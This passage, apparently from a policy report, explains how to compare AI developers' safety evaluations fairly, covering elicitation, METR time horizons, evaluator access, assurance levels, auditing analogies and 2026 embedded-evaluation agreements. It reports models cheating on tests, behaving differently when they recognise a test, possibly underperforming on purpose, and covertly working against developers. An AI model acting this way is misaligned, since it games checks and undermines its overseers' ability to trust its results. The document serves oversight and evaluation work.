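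To prevent this, the Network recommends choosing prompts and settings on one group of tasks and taking the final score from another. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap between groups and no looking at the final group beforehand. This keeps a lucky prompt from inflating the final score, but it doesn't correct for an extra month of work on one model. To limit that difference, the evaluator can apply the same stopping rule to every model, such as ending work when three successive changes have each added less than one point to the score on the tuning tasks.

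If resources allow, an evaluator should test the models both under identical settings and with the best effort for each. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of prompts and tools probably didn't produce that order. If the order changes, as it does for the two prompts above, the evaluator should publish both results and base any ranking on the one that fits the claim. Statistically correcting for weak elicitation is worse than running either test.

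### What comparisons on common tests have found

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which developer's models scored better would therefore depend on whether the score penalised refusals or only false statements. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

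OpenAI cautioned that the exercise was not meant to provide exact comparisons, because the companies had different access to the models and each knew its own far better. Both companies had also relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so the results don't describe the models as customers would have encountered them.

Familiarity is less of a problem when the tester built none of the models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on almost all of them. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek may apply in its own service. The result is relevant to people who download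 the weights, but it does not show how DeepSeek's own app would respond.

Private testing firms also run common tests, and the reasoning setting can affect their results. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Suppose such a test gives a rate of 60% for Alder's model at maximum effort and 12% for Birch's at high effort. Because the effort settings differ, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

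The guessing rate is also a poor guide to how many false answers a user will see. If Alder's model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest, it gives a false answer to 12% of all questions. If Birch's model answers 40% correctly and guesses on 12% of the rest, it gives a false answer to about 7%. In this example, Alder's model guesses at five times the rate of Birch's but gives less than twice as many false answers.

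For safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a ranking in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions.

### METR's capability update

METR has long given public models a shared set of tasks and estimated a time horizon for each model, usually for a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements for METR in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

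Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A comparison that uses only automatically scored tasks would miss these weaknesses, and two developers' models might be equally good at coding but differ greatly in research judgement.

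Outsiders have also examined how much the horizons depend on METR's analysis, which treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons of individual models changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

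This is more reassuring for the overall trend than for a comparison of two developers, which depends on the individual horizons. But part of the error cancels when both models have done the same tasks, because a mistake about how long a task takes people affects both estimates. If one model's estimated horizon rises by 28% and the other's by 47%, the ratio between them changes by only about 15%.

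Errors do not always affect models equally. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. It explained that the results were becoming more sensitive to modeling choices as models came close to solving all the tasks. The longer tasks in the November update should reduce this sensitivity if the human times for them are reliable. Even the doubling time might be biased if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

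Ratios of horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because a tenfold ratio may mean a small lead or a very large one, an evaluator should give both horizons along with the ratio.

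METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity, so some models may have no time-horizon estimate. An evaluator who uses the developer's previous model instead reintroduces the version effect.

### Results that developers produce themselves

For many dangerous abilities, the only published results come from the developers, who choose their own test settings, so readers need to know what those settings were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report that follows the standard gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty and a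 human score for comparison. It also states which results would show that the model does or does not have a dangerous ability. If publishing some of these details would help an attacker, the developer can instead show them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two of the three researchers judged each criterion independently. All three then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

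| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA (questions on laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The reports did better collectively than individually. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight were fully met. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying its rivals. No report met the other seven criteria, which included a full account of the elicitation. This is the most serious gap for a comparison, because a reader cannot tell whether a company made ten attempts or one, or how hard it worked on its prompts.

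All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, so readers could not tell how its model compared with experts. OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but left out confidence intervals, without which readers could not judge how much of a difference between models might be due to chance.

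The format of the questions mattered even more. OpenAI had its models pick a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer. On this harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. The format alone changed o3's score by 15 points, so two equally capable models could appear that far apart if one developer used the easier version and another used the harder one.

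OpenAI also changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions. It disclosed the change clearly, and the new version was harder and more realistic, but its scores cannot be compared with scores from the original.

The counts are evidence about reporting, not risk. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard does not assess test quality, so a developer could describe a weak test perfectly. The counts can still help an evaluator decide which published scores to use. If two reports list the same format, the same number of attempts and similar safeguards, their scores may be worth comparing. If not, the evaluator can often rerun the test on the public models or ask the developers for the missing settings. If neither is possible, the evaluator should use each company's results only to compare that company's own models.

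### Cheating and test recognition

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers online or disabling a test their code fails. This appears to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it evaluated.

The scoring rule has to treat cheating the same way for every model. Suppose Alder's model solves 30% of tasks honestly and passes another 15% by cheating, while Birch's solves 40% honestly and never cheats. Alder leads by 5 points if the cheats count and trails by 10 if they do not. Cheats should not count toward most claims about ability, but the evaluator should report their frequency separately, since a model that cheats on tests may also take forbidden shortcuts at work. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need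 it, using another model to search the records of each run for cheating, and checking a sample of that model's findings by hand.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose two models each disobey an instruction 10% of the time when they think the situation is real, and never when they recognise a test. If Alder's model recognises 20% of the tests and Birch's recognises 80%, the evaluator will see disobedience in 8% of Alder's runs and 2% of Birch's. Alder's model looks four times as disobedient, although the two would behave the same in real use. Giving both models the same test does not correct this, because the same clues lead Birch's model to recognise a test more often.

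An evaluator could try leaving out the runs in which a model says it is being tested. In this example, that would give 10% for both models if they always said so when they recognised a test. They may not, and the Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. There is no established way yet to measure this unspoken recognition.

Similar doubts apply to tests of ability, because a model might do badly on purpose. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. An evaluator that sees only the final answers of another company's model cannot make this check, so it should place less trust in a low score from that model.

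## Recording what access the evaluator had

Readers can take an evaluator's limited access into account only if the report describes that access. To compare developers, they also need every report to describe access in the same terms.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of terms for describing an evaluator's access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate categories, because a company may be generous with one and strict with another.

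### Access to the model

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the product on sale | Abilities that the filters hide, and any danger until customers are already exposed to it |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers before release, sometimes with the reasoning visible and the filters off | Behaviour that none of the prompts happens to trigger, such as a backdoor |
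| Grey-box | Also see how probable the model finds each possible word, observe some of its internal activity and train it on new data | Behaviour that shows up only when the evaluator can alter the model's internal activity |
| White-box | Also inspect and change all the internal activity, and train the model towards any goal | Dangers outside the model, such as careless monitoring by staff |

The label "black-box" covers both evaluators who can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators who cannot. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to grow a virus, evaluators without the helpful-only version cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or has only been trained to refuse.

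Grey-box access makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). One who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate the 0.1% directly, if they know what wording to look for. Further training can also bring out abilities that prompting does not, which gives a better estimate of the most the model could do.

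Companies have reasons to restrict evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and that an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to criminals. They think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and limiting what each evaluator may see.

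### Information and time

The taxonomy divides information into training data, the settings in which the model runs, the company's own tests and its safeguards. Disclosure in each category can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, a minimal disclosure is a bare assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A substantial disclosure describes the methods and sample sizes, so the evaluator can judge how good the tests were. A comprehensive disclosure includes the full reports and transcripts, which the evaluator needs to check that the company described its results correctly.

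The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5. In a short evaluation, testers can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they usually have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a long evaluation, however, the company may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results on an outdated version.

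Extra access of one kind cannot fully make up for a lack of another. A complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, and a team with five days to read a thousand internal documents can make little use of them. An access record should therefore state what the evaluator used as well as what the company offered.

Evaluators should also record which stages of a model's development they had access to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A taxonomy designed for tests of dangerous capabilities largely leaves out a company's procedures, so evaluators who study those procedures should also record which staff they could interview and which decisions they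 could examine.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels. Access Level 1 consists of black-box access, mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds word probabilities, further training and details of the company's test methods, and Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more time. They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for significantly more capable models, and Level 3 when a release decision depends on the results.

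The levels don't distinguish between evaluations that fall short of Level 1, and many of the differences that matter for a comparison are between those evaluations. An evaluator with only a week falls short of Level 1 however much else the company provides, and so does an evaluator who just buys the product. The underlying list of items is therefore a more useful record of access than the level.

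### How much confidence the access supports

An assurance level describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves, as distinct from what access the evaluator had in reaching it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with black-box access and written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
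| AAL-2, moderate | At least months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | The evaluator reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the evaluator did not sample, and sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
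| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that point, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 looked infeasible.

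An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high assurance level does not mean that the company is safe. A clean result at a low level may mean little. Suppose that half of all developers have a serious gap between their written procedures and what their staff do, and that an AAL-1 review finds such a gap 20% of the time and an AAL-2 review 80% of the time. Evaluators at either level could truthfully write "we found no serious gap", but the chance that the developer has one would be 44% after a clean AAL-1 review and 17% after a clean AAL-2 review.

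The two proposals also define "black-box access" differently. Brundage and colleagues include a model's raw scores for each possible next word in the black-box access of AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify those scores as grey-box. Two evaluators could both report "black-box access" when only one of them could measure rare behaviour directly, which is another reason to list the items.

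### What financial auditors do when evidence is missing

The idea of assurance levels comes from auditing. ISAE 3000, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions, and distinguishes two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. They also have to summarise the work so that readers can see how much of it supports the conclusion.

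AI evaluators can state a conclusion positively, as in "Alder's filter blocks at least 95% of these requests", or negatively, as in "we saw no sign that Birch's filter fails". A ranking that puts these two conclusions side by side compares a measurement of one filter with a lack of evidence that the other fails.

A second standard, ISA 705, covers cases where an auditor could not obtain the evidence needed, known as scope limitations. The auditor considers how serious any undetected errors could be and how much of the accounts they could affect. If the possible errors are material but confined to one area, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are sound except for the possible effects in that area. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means giving none. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when they have the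 evidence and it shows that the accounts are badly wrong. An evaluator who writes "we could not assess Birch's monitoring" is disclaiming an opinion, and readers should not treat this as an adverse one.

The standard also covers cases where a company's managers withhold evidence. The auditor first asks them to reconsider, then raises the matter with the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor resigns where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Suppose Birch refuses to share its monitoring logs. The evaluator could ask to stage harmful activity to see whether the monitor catches it. If Birch refuses that too, the evaluator can still report on the public model's abilities, which do not depend on the monitor. It should give no opinion on Birch's risk as a whole, because a failing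 monitor could make many kinds of harm more likely.

Auditors of large corporate groups also work with uneven evidence. Under ISA 600, the group auditor may examine one subsidiary's accounts in full and check only a few balances at another, but is responsible for a single opinion on the whole group. Because small errors can add up, the auditor uses a stricter threshold for each subsidiary than for the group. If an error of $10 million would be material to the group and the auditor applied that same threshold to each subsidiary, three undetected errors of $9 million could add up to $27 million.

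This approach suits an evaluator who has studied some of a developer's models closely and others only briefly, but it helps less with comparing developers. In a group audit, the auditor gives an opinion on the combined accounts without claiming that one subsidiary's books are more accurate than another's. To make such a claim about Alder and Birch, an evaluator needs comparable evidence on both, however much evidence it has in total.

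### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules, such as those on when a company may count a sale as revenue. Evaluators who watch a model disable a test have no such rule for how much risk to record, and two of them could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten. ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria before a practitioner accepts the work, but there are no criteria for the risk of losing control of AI that most experts accept.

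Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on them. An auditor could be certain that a company ran such a benchmark correctly and still not know whether the model was safe.

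Her objection applies less to matters of fact. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests before release, whether it followed its own policy, and whether the model on sale is the one it tested. Much of AAL-2 consists of checks like these, which do not require a standard for measuring risk, although someone still has to decide how much each fact matters.

Financial auditors can also use money to decide where to look. A subsidiary with 1% of a group's sales will often get little attention. In an AI company, a model that only fifty employees use could account for most of the danger, so an evaluator cannot safely leave out the small parts. AI evaluators also usually have less power to insist on access. Many countries give a company's auditor a legal right to see its books, and a disclaimer of opinion can alarm lenders and regulators. An AI evaluator generally depends on a contract with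 the developer, and the developer may face few consequences for refusing access.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Publication rights were disputed before the latest agreements began. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

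Two days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. The METR team can use internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

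Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The terms agreed with METR may not apply to them. An access record therefore has to include the evaluator's name and the terms, not just the statement that outside evaluators examined Anthropic.

OpenAI's four agreements, announced on November 16, divide the work by subject. The table draws on Transluce's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the OpenAI passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

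| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected public and unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Analysis of model internals by researchers working within OpenAI |
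| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples of model versions, outputs and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, their full reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents |

A safety case is a company's structured argument that a system is safe enough to develop or use. Access to such documents goes beyond what AAL-1 requires, but six weeks is too short for AAL-2. Goodfire's agreement is just as hard to place on a single scale. It involves close study of model internals, which Charnock and colleagues considered in January to be beyond current practice, but the findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. A record should cover both depth of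 access and independence, because they are separate matters.

Publication terms also differ. Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

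Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's and expects a broader assessment in early 2027. METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI may be equally skilled, but the Anthropic team can follow a problem through much of the company, while the OpenAI team is studying one training run. If METR found more problems at Anthropic over the same months, the difference in access would be a plausible reason.

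Some of these evaluators have also adopted good ways to record their conditions. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined and how these decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. It will set out its conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside evaluations. METR opened its November review of Anthropic's risk report with a short statement of who could redact what and of METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

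More agreements may follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Calling someone an auditor does not establish how much access they have. If one company gives its auditor six weeks and another gives a year, both could keep the pledge, but their audits would not be comparable.

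Companies' accounts of outside testing can fill in part of a record. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It added that testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. But readers cannot tell from a list of testers whether each had the same versions, for the same number of days and with the same safeguards switched off.

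### An access table for three developers

Suppose an evaluator is preparing a report on Alder, Birch and a third invented developer, Cedar. Alder has been open, Birch has cooperated within limits, and Cedar has turned down every request.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | October 5 to November 27 | November 2 to 13 | November 2 to 27 |
| Weekdays | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Models | Public and internal | Public and internal | Public |
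| Safeguards off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasoning | Full | Full | Summaries |
| Further training | Yes | No | No |
| Documents | Safety case, monitoring logs, incident records | Safety case | Published system card |
| Staff | 12 interviews | Written answers | None |
| Requests refused | Training data | Monitoring logs, further training | All |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in agreed categories | Redactions, and no results on the internal model | None |

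The row for refused requests distinguishes evidence a developer withheld from evidence the evaluator never requested. Without it, if an evaluator forgot to request Birch's logs, Birch would appear to have withheld them.

An evaluator can compare two developers on a claim only if it has the access that the claim requires at both. Fewer comparisons are therefore possible than a reader might expect from the amount of evidence.

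| Claim | Alder and Birch | Alder and Cedar | Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of public models with safeguards on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability of public models with safeguards off | Yes, using prompts alone | Only if Cedar's scores higher with its safeguards on | Only if Cedar's scores higher with its safeguards on |
| Ability of internal models | Yes, but not for publication | No | No |
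| Monitoring of internal use | No | No | No |
| Overall risk from the developer | No | No | No |

Each "yes" also depends on equal effort. The evaluator had four times as long with Alder as with Birch, so it should compare only tests that it completed in the same way at both. Suppose it runs the same 200 hacking tasks with safeguards off. Alder's model completes 18% and Birch's 31% when the evaluator uses prompts alone. Alder's completes 41% after further training, which Birch did not allow. Alder's model looks more capable by 10 percentage points if the evaluator compares its best result for each company, but Birch's is ahead by 13 when the methods are the same. The report should still include the 41% as a finding about Alder alone. The evaluator can't compare the risk from thieves who steal a model and train it further, because nobody knows how much Birch's model would improve.

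Despite Cedar's refusals, the evaluator can still make some comparisons with safeguards off. Suppose Cedar's public model completes 30% of the tasks with its safeguards on. Switching off a filter should not make a model worse at hacking, so without safeguards it would probably complete at least 30%. That is well above Alder's 18%, so the evaluator can conclude that Cedar's model is more capable than Alder's with prompts alone. It cannot rank Cedar's model against Birch's, whose 31% might be above or below Cedar's score without safeguards. If Cedar's model had completed only 5%, the evaluator could not have ranked it against either company's model, since the low score might reflect a weak model or a strong filter.

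The evaluator can give an opinion on Alder's overall risk, with an exception for the training data it did not see. It should disclaim an opinion on Birch and Cedar, because it has seen neither company's monitoring records. Alder will then be the only company with an overall finding, perhaps a critical one, and some readers will conclude that it is the riskiest of the three. To discourage this, the evaluator should print the two disclaimers beside the finding on Alder and list the refused requests that led to them.

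## Using confidential evidence that readers cannot see

An evaluator that reads a developer's internal files knows more than it can publish. Its opinion on Alder's overall risk, for example, would rest largely on monitoring logs and incident records that readers will never see, so readers would have to take that opinion partly on trust. When a report compares several developers, readers have to trust evidence that the evaluator gathered under different agreements.

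### From a private document to a public conclusion

Suppose Alder's monitor has raised 400 alerts about the company's AI agents in six months. Alder gives the evaluator the logs for the last three months, which contain 200 alerts. The evaluator has time to read 50 and judges 10 of them serious, so its draft gives a rate of 20%. Alder asks the evaluator to remove the numbers, because rivals could use them to estimate how heavily the company relies on agents. The published report mentions only that "a minority of the alerts we sampled were serious".

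Readers lost information at each step. Alder chose the months, the evaluator chose the sample and decided what counted as serious, and Alder then removed the figures. If another developer's logs go through the same steps and 4% of its alerts are serious, the published result will also be "a minority". Only the evaluator can tell that one rate is five times the other.

The evaluator's judgement matters most when the documents are ambiguous. METR noted in its November 5, 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so another evaluator could have read the same files and reached a different conclusion.

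Confidential files are also a security problem. METR's *Updates* page describes two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator holding secrets from several rivals is a more valuable target than one working with a single company, so a developer may reasonably insist that evaluators read its files on its own computers and take no copies. But then an evaluator who has moved on to Birch's files can't go back to Alder's to check that it judged a similar document the same way. Writing the scoring rules before opening either company's files reduces the risk of inconsistent judgments.

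### What publication rights do to a comparison

A developer with a veto can block an entire report. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reports on Alder and ten on Birch, and four in each set are critical. Birch has a veto and blocks three of its four critical reports. Readers then find criticism in 40% of the reports on Alder (four of ten) and 14% of those on Birch (one of seven), although the two companies did equally well.

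The veto doesn't make a favourable report on Birch less reliable, provided the evaluator wrote it as it would have without the veto. The missing reports distort the evidence, and readers can allow for them only if they know the evaluator wrote them. However, an evaluator who expects a veto may soften its criticism to get a report published, and then the published reports are misleading too.

When a developer has the right to redact an evaluator's report, the report is still published, but it may lack the evidence readers need to compare developers. Suppose an evaluator tests five safeguards at each of two companies, Alder and Birch, and gets three strong results and two weak ones at both. Alder may redact only customer data and details of its model's design, while Birch may redact anything that is not already public. If Birch removes its two weak results, readers see three strong results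 out of five for Alder and three out of three for Birch. Limiting every developer's redactions to the same narrow list of categories would prevent this.

If Alder can delay its report by 90 days and Birch cannot, two reports published on the same day will describe Alder's models as they were 90 days earlier than Birch's. The best scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by 14 points a year, or about 3.5 points in 90 days. A delay can also hold back a report until after people needed it. When METR published its November assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A 90-day delay would have left investors without the assessment at the time of the planned sale.

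If a developer can withdraw partway through, it may take back both access and permission to use what the evaluator has already learned. In a report that keeps companies anonymous, a withdrawal can also reveal a finding about the company that left. Suppose the evaluator sends four companies a draft stating that two of them had a serious undisclosed incident. One company withdraws, and the published version states that one of three did. Anyone who has read both versions now knows that the company that left had an incident. The evaluator can avoid this by setting a withdrawal deadline that passes before it shows anyone its findings.

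### METR's exercise with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The first such exercise ran from February to March 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used these models themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives a conclusion about the industry but does not rank the four companies. Shlegeris classes the report as deliberately hard to use for comparison.

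A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, but METR had nobody in that position at the other three companies.

Unequal evidence weakens a conclusion about an industry less than it weakens a ranking, though how much less depends on the wording. To say that at least one of the four companies has a monitor that staff can switch off unnoticed, an evaluator needs good evidence about only one company, but to say that none does, it needs good evidence about all four. To rank them, it needs evidence on all four that is also comparable. An evaluator with a researcher embedded in one company can therefore support the "at least one" claim long before the other two, but it has to take care not to present what it learned there as typical of the rest.

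Anonymity also protects companies less when there are only a few of them. If a report states that three of four companies lack some safeguard, the fourth knows which three they are.

METR has since done embedded work at a second company, OpenAI. Its publications include an October 2026 report for which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. That makes the evidence on the two companies more alike, but two people did the work at OpenAI and one did it at Anthropic, about seven months apart. Either company could have changed its systems a good deal in that time.

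### Five reports on one company

Terms can differ almost as much when the evaluator and developer stay the same. METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and saw both redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It published five more reports on the company's risks and research in 2026.

| Date and subject | Private material METR saw | Anthropic's publication rights | Redactions |
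|---|---|---|---|
| March 12, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted risk report and other materials | Not given in METR's summary | Five passages of Anthropic's own report |
| May 8, automated research | Additional materials, some from an earlier review | Not given in METR's summary | None that Anthropic asked METR to comment on |
| October 20, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal risk report only | Veto, and redaction of any part | None |
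| November 5, automated research | Private risk report and extensive other data | Redaction of any non-public information | METR describes all those that mattered to its conclusions |
| November 5, acceleration of research | Internal data over about 11 weeks, and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a very misleading measure of Anthropic's openness. The review of October 20 has none, but Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. They made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions. The acceleration assessment has the most important redactions because METR saw so much more. Suppose an evaluator reads 10 documents at Birch and may discuss all of them, and reads 100 at Alder and may discuss 40. Alder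 has redacted 60% and Birch nothing, but the evaluator can tell readers about 30 more documents from Alder than from Birch.

The redactions also differ in kind. In March, Anthropic removed five passages from its own report. METR (2026) had the full text, so it could judge whether the public version left out anything important. In November, Anthropic removed material from METR's reports. METR again knew what was missing, but these redactions removed some of the support for its own argument.

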